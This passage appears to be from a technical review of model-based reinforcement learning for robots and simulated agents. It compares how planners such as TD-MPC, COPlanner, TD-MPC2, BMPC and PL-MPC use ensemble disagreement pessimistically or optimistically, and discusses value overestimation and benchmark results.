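Besides the penalty, the full method differs from plain TD-MPC in its cautious value learning, its five value networks instead of two, and its balance of old and new data during fine-tuning. The table is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the penalty alone. The robot results also come from only 18 trials and two training runs per entry.

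### What the penalty adds while the networks are frozen

Feng and colleagues also removed each change separately on the D4RL tasks and found that the penalty improved performance both before and during fine-tuning. When they varied λ, positive values almost always beat λ = 0. They present these results as learning curves and don't report the average gain.

The part of those curves before fine-tuning is good evidence about pessimism during acting. Offline training does not use the planner, so changing λ affects which actions the agent chooses but not what the networks learn at that stage. Any systematic difference in return must therefore come from the penalty at decision time. Feng and colleagues found such a difference even though they had already made the value learning cautious.

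However, the planner was still pessimistic at λ = 0, because its value estimate was the lower of the estimates from two value networks picked at random. If the five networks' estimates are roughly normally distributed, this puts the terminal value about 0.56 standard deviations below their mean on average. The experiment thus compared a mildly pessimistic planner with a more pessimistic one, and it does not show how either would compare with a planner that averaged the five estimates.

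The best λ varied between tasks. Feng and colleagues point out that changing it requires no retraining, so it is easy to tune in a simulator. On a real robot, each candidate value still has to be tested, and a truly frozen agent may get no trial period.

The variety of the data also had a large effect. For the reach task, Feng and colleagues trained the full method on 100 recorded attempts from a policy that succeeded about half the time, and its success rate before fine-tuning was 0%. Adding 20 exploratory attempts raised the full method's success rate to 72% and plain TD-MPC's from 0% to 50%. The extra attempts may have helped because they included many poor actions, which gave the networks examples of what to avoid. A penalty can discourage actions that are missing from the data, but it gives the planner no information about which of them would have worked.

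*Acting in the Face of Uncertainty*, a bachelor's thesis (van Wolfswinkel, 2024), also found a benefit in a small study of tree search. It trained world models on five million recorded frames of Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The planner searched a tree of possible moves and subtracted a penalty from each predicted reward. Five networks with a penalty on their disagreement scored 10.6, compared with 6.3 for a single network without a penalty. The five networks gave no such improvement without the penalty, but too large a penalty coefficient cut the score to zero. Penalties based on dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to produce varied predictions, didn't help. Forbidding moves that were rare in the data raised the score to 9.9, but this version used the real game to look up which states the moves would reach. The study covers one game with three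 training runs per method, and the five-network score has a standard error of 1.6. That score is also the best among several coefficients, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat.

### When fine-tuning begins

Once an agent trains on its own attempts, the penalty also affects what it learns. Feng and colleagues expected the penalty to shrink on its own. As the planner explores cautiously and the networks learn from the new data, the value networks should disagree less, so a fixed λ subtracts less. This works for plans close to what the agent tries, but the disagreement can persist for plans that the penalty keeps it from trying.

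In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, positive values of λ usually beat zero during fine-tuning as well, but a value as large as 20 sometimes hurt. The best λ could also differ between the offline and online stages, but they used the same value in both for simplicity. As a result, a better online score might mean that the penalty led the agent to collect more useful data, or only that the agent made better choices with the networks it had. Collecting data with one λ and evaluating the same networks with another would separate these two effects.

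The setting also favours caution. The robot had only 20 attempts per task and usually received a reward only for success or partial success, so it would often learn little about how to succeed from an attempt that strayed far from the recorded behaviour. On a version of the pick task with added distractor objects, the full method's success rate rose from 22% to 67% in 20 attempts. When Feng and colleagues changed the object's colour and shape instead, the success rate was 0% both before and after 20 attempts. An agent with millions of steps could tolerate many more failed experiments, so this evidence for a penalty during fine-tuning may not apply to ordinary online learning.

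The full method's lead over plain TD-MPC could also shrink with new data. On the reach task without the exploratory recordings, the lead fell from 17 points after ten attempts (61% versus 44%) to 6 points after twenty (89% versus 83%). On the pick task, however, it grew from zero to 22 points.

### Measuring uncertainty with a single model

An agent doesn't need an ensemble to detect that its estimates are unreliable. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the estimates that one model and one value network give for the same state at different rollout lengths. The estimate at length k adds k predicted rewards to the value of the state where the rollout ends:

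$$\hat v^k(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{i+1}+\gamma^k\hat v(s_k)\Big].$$

At k = 0 the estimate comes from the value network alone, and the model contributes more as k grows. If the model and the value network were both perfect, all the estimates would be equal, so their standard deviation can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the value network rates a state at 10. The model predicts a reward of 1 on each of the next two steps, and the value network rates the two following states at 8 and 6. The three estimates of the first state's value are then 10, 8.2 and 6.76, with a mean of 8.3 and a standard deviation of 1.3. An agent that avoids uncertainty might subtract the standard deviation from the mean and use 7.0 as the state's value, and one that seeks uncertainty might add it and use 9.6.

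This measure misses errors on which the model and the value network agree. The risk is greatest for agents such as Dreamer, whose value network learns only from rollouts in the model and so becomes consistent with it. In a test with another agent, Muesli, the disagreement was, as intended, low on game levels from training and higher on new ones. It fell on new levels as the agent trained on more levels.

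Filos and colleagues tested three uses of the measure, only one of which was pessimistic:

- **Exploration during learning.** They changed a simulated walking task so that it gave no reward below a threshold, which made rewards harder to find. At a threshold of 0.3, Dreamer scored 570 out of 1,000. A planner that used the average estimate scored 690, and one that *added* the disagreement as a bonus scored 1,000. At a threshold of 0.5 the scores were 80, 210 and 330. Each is an average of three runs.
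- **Acting under distribution shift.** In a 5 × 5 grid, they removed one corner cell from the training data and then made the environment more random. An agent that subtracted the disagreement still avoided the corner. They measured how often the agent reached the cell, so the test shows that the penalty steers an agent away from unfamiliar states, but not that avoiding them raises its return.
- **Planning.** On five MinAtar games, an agent that averaged the estimates for different lengths scored 22.0 on Breakout, compared with 13.8 for one-step estimates alone and 4.2 for five-step estimates alone. It also did better on three other games and about equally well on the fifth. There was no penalty in this test, and the averages also served as value targets during training, so the gain is not evidence for pessimistic acting.

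The exploration result suggests that a frozen agent's penalty shouldn't be carried over to an agent that is still learning. On the walking task, the learning agent did best when it sought out the disagreement that a pessimistic planner would avoid. The robot experiments don't contradict this, because the robot began with recorded successes and had few attempts, while the walker had a million steps to find rewards.

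### Recent work on frozen agents

The direct comparisons with and without a penalty date from 2023 and 2024, and the robot study used the first version of TD-MPC. More recent work often keeps the penalty and changes something else. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* applies the penalty in simulated training rollouts, where coefficients of 0.5 or less let the policy exploit the model and a coefficient of 1 gave good results.

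*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the penalty in the planner used for acting. Its method, RefPlan, uses the current episode to estimate what kind of environment the agent is in. It evaluates candidate plans under several plausible environments, applies a penalty like LOOP's, and averages the resulting plans. Across five offline methods, RefPlan raised the original policy's score by 11.6% on average, and LOOP raised it by 5.3%. Both planners penalise disagreement, so this comparison cannot show what the penalty contributes. Adding LOOP to policies trained with MOPO raised the score on 10 of 15 datasets but lowered it on 5, so a penalty doesn't always make planning safe. On Hopper's most varied dataset, LOOP lowered the score from 73.2 to 55.6, while RefPlan raised it to 77.2.

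Planning helped most clearly when the agent started in an unfamiliar state. Jeong and colleagues trained a two-legged walker on good recordings with CQL, a conservative offline method, then started it in states taken from a random policy's data. Its score dropped from 108.9 to 65.0. Planning with LOOP raised the score to 86.0, and planning with RefPlan raised it to 92.6. Unlike a fixed policy, a planner can work out a response to such states when it reaches them.

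An agent with frozen weights can still use its observations to correct its plans. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, studied robots that no longer carry out commands accurately, for instance because a joint has slipped. Their system estimates the distortion of the commands that best explains the robot's recent movements, then adjusts later commands to cancel it. On a simulated pushing task, this raised the success rate from 65% to 86% without changing the model. A disagreement penalty could easily miss such a fault, because every network in an ensemble would base its prediction on the command as given.

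## COPlanner: avoiding uncertainty in simulated rollouts, seeking it when acting

*COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a planner to agents that keep collecting data and, like MBPO, train a policy on rollouts in a learned model. The planner avoids uncertain predictions when it generates simulated training data and seeks them out when it chooses real actions. It works the same way in both cases, except that the sign of the uncertainty term changes.

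### One planner with two signs

The planner measures uncertainty by how much an ensemble of N dynamics networks disagrees about the next state:

$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\big(\hat T^{(n)}(s,a)-\mu'\big)^2,$$

where T̂⁽ⁿ⁾ is the prediction of network n and μ′ is the average prediction. To choose an action, the planner takes four steps:

1. It draws K candidate actions from the policy. K is five when the base agent is MBPO and four when it is DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer.
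2. It runs the model H steps ahead from each candidate (again five or four), and the policy chooses the later actions.
3. It adds up the predicted rewards and, separately, the disagreement along the way.
4. It combines the two sums into a score and returns the candidate with the highest score.

Let r_i and u_i be the predicted reward and the disagreement i steps ahead, with i = 0 for the candidate action itself. For simulated rollouts, the score subtracts the uncertainty:

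$$\sum_{i=0}^{H} r_i-\alpha_c\sum_{i=1}^{H}u_i.$$

For actions in the environment, the score adds it:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H} r_i+\alpha_o\sum_{i=1}^{H}u_i.$$

Both coefficients are positive. The formulas leave out the disagreement about the candidate action itself, though the published pseudocode includes it.

Suppose one candidate action has a total predicted reward of 10 and a total disagreement of 3, and another has a reward of 9 and a disagreement of 0.5. With the MBPO settings, α_c = 2 and α_o = 1, their scores in a simulated rollout are 4 and 8, so the policy trains on the second action. In the environment their scores are 13 and 9.5, so the agent executes the first.

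Neither term changes the rewards the policy learns from. MOPO lowers the reward of uncertain imagined transitions, while COPlanner is designed to avoid generating them. The bonus is also not part of the policy's objective, so the policy does not learn to seek uncertainty for its own sake.

This planner searches much less than the planners in the TD-MPC family. If five candidates are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest-scoring one is overrated by about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with about 3 for the best of 512. The score also has no terminal value for the search to exploit. Acting on overrated plans is therefore probably a smaller problem for COPlanner than for an agent such as EfficientTDMPC, and a bonus that helps COPlanner might not help EfficientTDMPC.

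### Why try an action that may be overrated

The case for optimism is that when an agent tries an overrated action, it gets data that correct the mistake. According to *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that acts greedily on optimistic values chooses actions that are either uncertain or actually good.

Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the agent's loss in a way that makes this argument precise. Let V(π) be the real value of a policy, Ṽ_k(π) the agent's estimate of it in episode k, π_k the policy the agent executes, and π* the best policy. The loss in one episode is

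$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_k)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\tilde V_k(\pi_k)\big]+\big[\tilde V_k(\pi_k)-V(\pi_k)\big].$$

If the agent is optimistic enough, its estimate for π_k is at least the real value of the best policy, so the first bracket is zero or negative. The loss then can't exceed the second bracket, which is how much the agent overestimates the value of the policy it is executing. Each episode adds data about that policy, so the overestimate should shrink.

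For a pessimistic agent, the second bracket is zero or negative, so the first one limits the loss. The first bracket contains the value of the best policy. The agent may never execute that policy, so new data won't necessarily reduce the bracket. Suppose the best policy is worth 12, but the agent estimates it at 10 and subtracts 3 for uncertainty, giving it a score of 7. If a familiar policy is worth 9 and scores 8.5, the agent will keep choosing the familiar one and lose 3 in every episode.

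Optimism has to fade as the agent learns, or the agent would keep giving up reward for information it already has. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a class of bonuses for epistemic uncertainty goes to zero once the agent is certain enough about the dynamics and rewards. A bonus for randomness in the environment would not fade this way.

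Wang and colleagues found signs of this correction in their trained models. On two tasks where the agent observes the robot's joints directly, COPlanner's model had a much lower prediction error than MBPO's. On two tasks with camera images, COPlanner's error was higher than DreamerV3's at first, which they attribute to the more varied data, but later fell well below it. On four camera tasks, they also found more varied states in the replay buffer with COPlanner than with DreamerV3 alone.

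### The gains, and which comparisons isolate acting

Wang and colleagues tested the MBPO version on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and on four simulated robots from the Gym benchmark (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid). They tested the DreamerV3 version on eight Control Suite tasks with camera images. Each result averages eight training runs. COPlanner raised MBPO's average performance by 16.9% on the Control Suite and 32.8% on Gym, and DreamerV3's by 9.6%. It also learned faster: on a walking task, COPlanner reached a return of 700 in about 60,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for MBPO.

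The gains varied a lot between tasks. After 150,000 steps, COPlanner's return was 5,268 on Ant and 4,834 on Humanoid, while MBPO's was 2,311 and 1,706. The difference was much smaller on Walker2d, where COPlanner's return was 4,595 and MBPO's was 4,221. On a cartpole task with rare rewards, DreamerV3 did slightly better without COPlanner (815) than with it (788).

These comparisons change the rollouts and the acting together. Ablations on four tasks, two for each base agent, separate them:

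| Comparison | Simulated rollouts | Actions in the environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent, then exploration only | Ordinary in both | Bonus added | Large improvement on all four tasks |
| Cautious rollouts only, then full COPlanner | Cautious in both | Bonus added | Full version best |
| Base agent, then cautious rollouts only | Caution added | Presumably ordinary in both | Smaller improvement, with problems on the camera tasks |

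With cautious rollouts alone, one training run on the sparse cartpole task failed to learn a useful policy, and early learning on the camera-based hopping task slowed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too much caution, because the rollouts may avoid states that are uncertain but also rewarding. Cautious rollouts worked better when the agent also collected real data about the states they avoided.

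The first two rows of the table treat the rollouts the same way and differ only in how the agent acts. The base agent executes an action straight from its policy, while COPlanner looks ahead to compare several candidate actions and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Looking ahead might help even without the bonus, so these rows don't isolate the bonus's effect.

A sweep over α_o is a cleaner test of the bonus because it changes only the coefficient, not the planner or the rollouts. On three tasks, with four runs per setting, the best values were between 0.5 and 1. With smaller values the agent explored too little, and with larger ones it pursued uncertainty and neglected reward. The kind of uncertainty seems to matter less than how it is used, since performance on the camera-based hopping task was similar when Wang and colleagues replaced the ensemble's disagreement with two other exploration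 measures.

None of these experiments tests pessimistic acting, with a negative coefficient in the environment. Testing it would have been easy, since the planner already uses a negative coefficient in the simulated rollouts. The results are good evidence that a bonus beats neutral acting on these tasks, but they don't measure the effect of a penalty. One can't extrapolate that effect from the sweep, because a penalty would reduce exploration but might also prevent falls that cut an episode short.

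The ablations also test how the agent acts only during training. As with the fine-tuned robot arm, only a comparison of different coefficients on the same frozen networks could show whether a trained agent should be cautious at evaluation.

### MEEE and its mixed results

COPlanner was not the first agent to divide the use of uncertainty in this way. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, had extended MBPO into an agent named MEEE. When MEEE acts, it makes several noisy copies of the policy's action and executes the one with the highest

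$$Q(s,a)+\lambda\hat V(s,a),$$

where Q is the value network's estimate and V̂ is the ensemble's disagreement about the next state. When it trains on imagined transitions, it gives each one the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{T\hat V}}+0.5.$$

The weight is 1 when the networks agree and approaches 0.5 as they diverge. With the published setting of T = 20, a disagreement of 0.05 gives a weight of 0.77, and one of 0.2 gives 0.52. Even the least reliable transitions therefore keep at least half their influence on the policy and the value network.

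Wang and colleagues criticise both parts, arguing that inaccurate transitions can still mislead the policy when given less weight, and that disagreement about a single step is often too small to separate the candidates. In their sweep over the planning horizon, COPlanner had a limited advantage over its base agents when it looked only one step ahead, which supports the second point.

MEEE's ablations give weaker support for optimistic acting than COPlanner's. On Humanoid, the exploration bonus alone did about as well as the full method. On Walker2d, the bonus alone did worse than plain MBPO, while weighting the imagined data without the bonus did well. Yao and colleagues suggest that Humanoid needs more exploration, and that weighting helps most when the model's errors are severe. They used only four training runs per method, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

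The evidence for the full method is also inconsistent. Yao and colleagues reported that MEEE clearly beat MBPO on Ant, Humanoid and Walker2d. When Wang and colleagues ran both methods, MEEE scored higher than MBPO on Ant, but lower on Walker2d (3,874 against 4,221) and much lower on Humanoid (654 against 1,706). An exploration bonus can evidently fail to help even when the agent is also cautious about its simulated data.

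### Optimism and the least accurate network

The argument for optimism assumes that uncertainty comes from missing data and that the agent can remove it by collecting more. But some of the disagreement in an ensemble of neural networks may come from one network that trained badly. Pacchiano and colleagues studied this in an agent called NARL, which builds on MBPO. For each imagined step, NARL passes the same state and action through every dynamics network, then keeps the highest predicted reward and the next state that the value network rates highest.

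They sorted the networks by accuracy and counted how often NARL selected each one. It most often selected those whose predictions lay farthest from the ensemble's average. These were also the least accurate, so the policy learned largely from the worst predictions. To remedy this, they excluded any network whose estimated return differed from the ensemble's mean by more than a fixed radius.

On the inverted pendulum, a simple balancing task, the average number of steps needed to solve it was as follows, over ten runs per setting:

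| Allowed radius | 3 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,850 | 2,350 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,575 | 3,225 |
| No limit | 2,000 | 2,775 | 5,850 |

Without a limit, the agent with ten networks needed almost three times as many steps as the agent with three, because a larger ensemble is more likely to contain an extreme prediction. The tightest radius made NARL select the networks almost uniformly, so most of its advantage with ten networks may have come from removing the optimism.

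NARL is optimistic in simulated rollouts, where COPlanner is cautious, so NARL's problems are stronger evidence against optimistic training data than against optimistic acting. Recent work still uses optimistic training data, however. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds a term to the model's training loss to push imagined transitions toward high-reward outcomes.

COPlanner never has to rely on a single network's favourable prediction when it acts, but one bad network can still inflate its bonus. If six of seven networks agree exactly and the seventh differs by 3, the variance is about 1.3, all of it due to the seventh network. Trying the action will produce a real outcome that network can train on. If the network learns from the outcome, the bonus disappears and the detour has used few real steps. If it keeps making such errors in new places, the agent will keep using real steps on them.

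### Pessimism about disturbances

Optimism about the environment can also produce a policy that works only under the conditions in which the agent trained. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) give the example of a car that must brake safely when the road is icy or the tyres are worn. Their method, RH-UCRL, trains an agent together with an adversary that disturbs it. Both act in the real environment during training.

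For any agent policy π and adversary policy π̄, the method computes two estimates of the return. The optimistic estimate, J⁽ᵒ⁾, assumes that the dynamics are as favourable to the agent as the model's margin of error allows. The pessimistic estimate, J⁽ᵖ⁾, assumes that they are as unfavourable as the same margin allows. In each episode t, the two sides use

$$\pi_t\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}J^{(o)}_t(\pi,\bar\pi),\qquad \bar\pi_t\in\arg\min_{\bar\pi}J^{(p)}_t(\pi_t,\bar\pi).$$

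The agent prepares for the worst adversary but is optimistic about the parts of the dynamics it does not know. The adversary chooses the disturbance that could do the most harm. This pessimism also helps exploration, because when the adversary tries a disturbance whose effect is uncertain, the model learns how harmful it is.

Curi and colleagues tested the resulting policies on six simulated robots by freezing each policy and training a new adversary against it. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall. H-UCRL, which trains the same kind of optimistic agent without an adversary, had good average returns but often did badly in the worst case. Another version kept the optimistic agent but gave the adversary a neutral estimate instead of a pessimistic one. On the inverted pendulum, it learned to balance against its training adversary but failed against the new one. Pessimism mattered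 less when the agent and adversary shared control of the same actions, possibly because the agent's own exploration then covered enough of the disturbances.

The optimistic agent in RH-UCRL still seeks out uncertain dynamics, so the experiment does not test a planner that avoids them. RH-UCRL also uses pessimism at the end of training, when it returns the policy from the episode with the highest pessimistic estimate. This is close to being pessimistic at evaluation, but it only selects the policy and does not affect how that policy picks its actions. The ablations vary how the agent and the adversary explore, and none isolates the effect of this final selection.

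## TD-MPC2 and BMPC: cautious value targets, an unpenalised planner

COPlanner and related methods train a policy on imagined rollouts and apply much of their caution when generating those rollouts. TD-MPC agents learn mostly from recorded steps and use the model to plan, so any caution has to go into the value targets, the policy's training or the planner. TD-MPC2, the 2023 successor to TD-MPC, has cautious value targets and a neutral planner. Its value estimates were still far too high on difficult tasks, and most later remedies have changed how the policy learns and left the planner unchanged.

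### Two ways of reading the same value networks

TD-MPC2 keeps TD-MPC's learning loop and MPPI planner, and trains five value networks, each of which estimates the return from a state and an action. The agent makes one training update for each step it stores. Each update samples short stretches of past experience and trains the encoder, dynamics, reward and value networks together. The policy network is trained separately to choose actions with high estimated values, with a small bonus for keeping its choices random.

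The pessimism is in the value target. For a recorded reward r and next state z′, Hansen and colleagues train all five networks toward

$$y = r+\gamma\,\min\big(\bar Q_i(z',a'),\,\bar Q_j(z',a')\big),\qquad a'\sim p(z'),$$

where p is the policy network and Q̄_i and Q̄_j are slowly updated copies of two value networks picked at random. The planner uses the value networks differently. Hansen and colleagues write its score with a single Q and no penalty term, and the baseline planner that Boyalakuntla and colleagues modify in PL-MPC averages two randomly picked networks for the terminal value. That makes it neutral, unlike the robot-arm planner of Feng and colleagues, which took the lower of two.

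The cautious targets still affect the planner indirectly, through the learned values. As in the robot-arm planner, taking the lower of two estimates deducts about 0.56σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the five estimates. Each target includes the estimated value of the next state, so the deductions accumulate. With γ = 0.99 and the same σ everywhere, the learned values would settle about 55σ too low. An equal deduction for every state doesn't change which plan scores highest. But if the networks disagree more along one path than another, a plan that ends on the path with more disagreement gets a lower terminal value, and the planner avoids it without applying a penalty of its own.

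Like any protection based on disagreement among value networks, this one misses the errors they share and those of the single dynamics network.

### A planner penalty for the offline agent

Hansen and colleagues did try a penalty in the planner, but only in a side experiment with an agent that had learned offline. They trained a world model with 19 million parameters on 80 tasks, using 545 million recorded steps from 240 earlier agents. When this agent acted, the planner subtracted a penalty at every step of a plan and from the terminal value:

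$$u=c\cdot\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i\cdot\operatorname{std}_i Q_i.$$

The idea comes from Feng and colleagues. Hansen and colleagues added the mean so that one value of c would work for tasks with very different returns. In a state valued at 100, c = 0.01 is equivalent to an ordinary penalty coefficient of 1, and c = 0.1 to one of 10. The formula only makes sense for positive values, since a negative mean would turn the penalty into a bonus.

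The average score was 56.5 without a penalty, 58.1 at c = 0.001 and 62.0 at c = 0.01, but 44.1 at c = 0.1. The trained networks were the same each time, so the differences come from acting alone. As in the robot-arm results, a frozen offline agent can gain from a moderate penalty when it acts, and lose more than that from a large one. The scores are single averages with no measure of variation, and the penalty could have lowered scores on some tasks even where the average rose.

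They put the penalty in the planner because, they argue, pessimism in the training objective tends to hold an agent back when it later learns online, while a planner penalty requires no retraining. They left the penalty out of every other experiment, including all 104 tasks on which TD-MPC2 learned online.

### The planner acts, but the policy supplies the values

The action a′ in the value target comes from the policy network, but the actions in the replay buffer come from the planner. The value networks therefore learn the return of a policy the agent rarely follows. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a policy mismatch and attributes persistent overestimation to it.

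Overestimation starts with the policy network, which is trained to choose actions that the value networks rate highly and so favours overrated ones. The next value target uses the value of such an action, which spreads the overestimate to earlier states. The planner, which plans several steps ahead, often finds a better action and executes that instead. The overrated action then never enters the replay buffer, so no real outcome corrects its value.

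Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph that has two end states, one of which has too high a value estimate. Starting on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always reaches the better end and collects a reward of 10. It never visits the overrated end, so the error remains, and when the agent later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone to the overrated end at once and learned its true value.

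So good planning can slow the correction of errors. A disagreement penalty in the acting planner might slow it further, because the agent would avoid uncertain actions that the policy still supplied to the value targets.

Trained agents often perform much better with the planner than with the policy alone. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, ran frozen TD-MPC2 agents on 103 tasks, both with the planner and with only the policy network. On the DeepMind Control Suite, the average return was 820 with the planner and 560 without it. Without the planner, success rates fell from 40% to 18% on simulated muscle control and from 65% to 48% on one set of manipulation tasks, but only from 84% to 82% on another. Cutting the number of candidate plans from 512 to 64 lowered the Control Suite return to 639. In these agents, a wider search seems to have gained more from finding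 good plans than it lost by exploiting errors.

To measure the overestimation, Lin and colleagues compared the value networks' estimates with the real discounted return of the policy network, averaged over 100 episodes. The estimate was 15% too high for a hopper with four action dimensions that had to stand, and 231% too high for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with dexterous hands, which has 61 action dimensions, it was 746% too high on a task called slide and 2,159% too high on running, which is more than 22 times the real return.

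Some of these percentages are large partly because the real return is small when the policy performs badly. A high estimate also doesn't necessarily ruin a plan, since overrating every end state equally leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. But TD-MPC2 did poorly on many of the humanoid tasks, and its estimates did not approach the real returns as training went on, so taking the lower of two networks' estimates was evidently not enough to correct the overestimation.

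Lin and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the mismatch can grow. Let δ_k be the largest difference between the real values of the planner and the policy after k rounds of learning, and ε_k the largest error of the value network. With C and ε_p for the errors of the model and the search, as in LOOP's bound,

$$\delta_k\le a\,\delta_{k-1}+b\,\epsilon_{k-1}+\frac{2C+\epsilon_p}{1-\gamma^H},\qquad a=\frac{1+\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H},\qquad b=\frac{2(\gamma+\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^H)}.$$

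At γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the factor a on the previous gap is about 66, and the factor b on the previous value error is about 13,200, so the mismatch could compound. But the upper bound is loose, as they acknowledge, so it cannot show that the gap grows in practice, and the measured errors are much better evidence.

### Holding the policy near the planner's actions

Their remedy takes fewer than ten lines of code. TD-M(PC)² stores the planner's action distribution μ with every step and trains the policy with the loss

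$$\mathcal L_\pi=-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+\beta\log\mu(a|s)\big].$$

The first term favours highly rated actions, the second keeps the policy random, and the third raises the loss when the policy picks actions the planner was unlikely to choose. Here β sets the strength of this constraint and is unrelated to disagreement. The value targets now mostly use actions similar to those in the replay buffer, whose real outcomes are known. Offline methods use the same kind of constraint for the same reason, but here the dataset keeps growing.

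Lin and colleagues deliberately left the planner unconstrained. They argue that tying the planner to the policy, as LOOP does, harms exploration and slows learning. Their agent is conservative only during training.

On the four tasks with measured overestimation, the constraint brought the value estimates much closer to the real returns. It also more than doubled average performance on 14 HumanoidBench tasks after two million steps. On seven hard Control Suite tasks the average rose only slightly, with clear gains on three dog tasks and little change on the humanoid ones. TD-M(PC)² also tended to move more cautiously, even though its planner had no penalty, while TD-MPC2 made exaggerated movements that matched its inflated values.

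An ablation on the trotting dog and the running humanoid suggests that most of the benefit came from keeping the policy close to the data. A weaker constraint performed about as well as the default, and so did a policy trained only to imitate the recorded actions, not to maximise value.

Stored plans were made with older networks, so a policy that imitates them may be learning from a planner much worse than the current one. TD-MPC2's buffer holds a million steps and the agent makes one update per step, so a plan drawn at random from a full buffer is on average about half a million updates old.

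Boyalakuntla and colleagues describe BOOM, another agent from 2025, as training its policy both to maximise value and to imitate the planner, with more weight on planner actions that have high estimated value. This should reduce the influence of poor old actions, but when the value estimates are wrong, it favours overrated ones. Weighting also cannot produce better actions than those already stored, so any stored plans BOOM relies on can still go out of date.

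### BMPC refreshes the plans

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) replaces old plans with new ones. In BMPC, the policy network is trained only to imitate the planner. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stored planner distribution and the policy's own, which measures how much the two distributions differ, with a small bonus for randomness. The value network does not appear in this loss, so the policy can learn an overrated action only if the planner has chosen it first.

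Goh and colleagues provide some outside support for imitation. They trained a small network to copy the finished TD-MPC2 planner and ran it without planning. The network scored 623 on the Control Suite, compared with 560 for TD-MPC2's own policy. Its success rate was higher on muscle control (35% against 18%) but lower on one set of manipulation tasks (19% against 48%). The uncertainty ranges are wide, and a finished planner is easier to copy than one that is still changing.

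Reanalyze keeps BMPC's targets up to date by replacing stored plans with new ones from the current networks. Doing this for every training example would be slow, so BMPC uses a lazy version that refreshes 20 examples every ten updates. Each update uses 256 examples, so BMPC refreshes 0.8% of the examples it uses, whereas earlier agents that reanalyze typically refresh 99%. The refreshed plans go back into the buffer, where later updates can use them. The procedure adds 10% to 20% to the training time.

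The refreshed plans create a new problem. The agent does not execute them, so the buffer contains no outcome for any new action they propose. Suppose the recorded action at some state is worth 9, and the planner now prefers another action, which the networks estimate is worth 12 but which is really worth 6. Reanalyze trains the policy toward the worse action, and the buffer has no data to correct the overestimate.

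The agent may still find the mistake. The policy supplies some of the acting planner's candidates, so if the agent returns to a similar state, it will probably try the overrated action and learn from the result. If it has stopped visiting such states, the error can persist. Any value target that relies on the policy's action there will then be too high, and the overestimate can spread to states the agent does visit.

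Designers thus have to choose between old plans that have been tested and current ones that have not. The case for caution is stronger for the untested plans, and Evers (2026), in a thesis on EfficientTDMPC, makes uncertainty-aware reanalyze one of that agent's main changes to the TD-MPC family.

Benchmark results don't clearly show which kind of plan is better to learn from. Boyalakuntla and colleagues compared five agents from the family, and the table averages their mean returns over 13 HumanoidBench tasks and four hard Control Suite tasks.

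| Agent | What the policy learns from | HumanoidBench | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Value networks | 362 | 549 |
| BMPC | Stored plans, partly refreshed | 527 | 943 |
| BOOM | Value networks and value-weighted plans | 667 | 937 |
| TD-M(PC)² | Value networks, held near stored plans | 674 | 882 |
| PL-MPC | As TD-M(PC)², plus executed actions weighted by return | 702 | 941 |

Every agent that learns from its planner beats TD-MPC2 by a wide margin. The margin on HumanoidBench is somewhat inflated, because the TD-MPC2 scores there come from public logs of two million steps, while the four newer agents trained for three million. BMPC has the highest average on the Control Suite but the lowest of the four newer agents on HumanoidBench. Planners that exploit their networks on old states would produce this weakness on bodies with many joints, but other differences between the agents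 could also produce it, and this comparison does not isolate the cause.

### PL-MPC puts a small penalty back into the planner

PL-MPC (2026) makes three changes to TD-M(PC)². One is the disagreement penalty, which applies only to the terminal value that the planner uses. Its coefficient is 0.25 at an average level of disagreement and 0.5 at most. The penalty is therefore smaller than the 0.56 standard deviations subtracted from each value target by using the lower of two networks' estimates.

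The second change is that the value targets include three rewards, instead of one, before the value network's estimate. The agent takes these rewards from the recorded trajectory where it can and predicts the rest with the model. More of each target therefore comes from real experience, but an older version of the planner chose the recorded actions, while the predicted steps follow the current policy.

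The third change is an additional imitation loss that weights each executed action by the return of its episode. Unlike BOOM's weights, these weights do not depend on the value networks. When Boyalakuntla and colleagues delayed the start of imitation from 200,000 to 750,000 steps, the return rose from 635 to 805 on a hard sitting task and from 855 to 971 on crawling, but fell from 466 to 414 on the hurdle course.

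They removed each change in turn on the two tasks where PL-MPC had improved most over its baseline. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over three training runs, with success rates in brackets.

| Version | Hard balancing task | Hurdle course |
|---|---|---|
| Full PL-MPC | 387 ± 255 (19%) | 466 ± 200 (19%) |
| Without the planner penalty | 206 ± 63 (0%) | 296 ± 21 (0%) |
| With one-step value targets | 186 ± 51 (0%) | 530 ± 275 (47%) |
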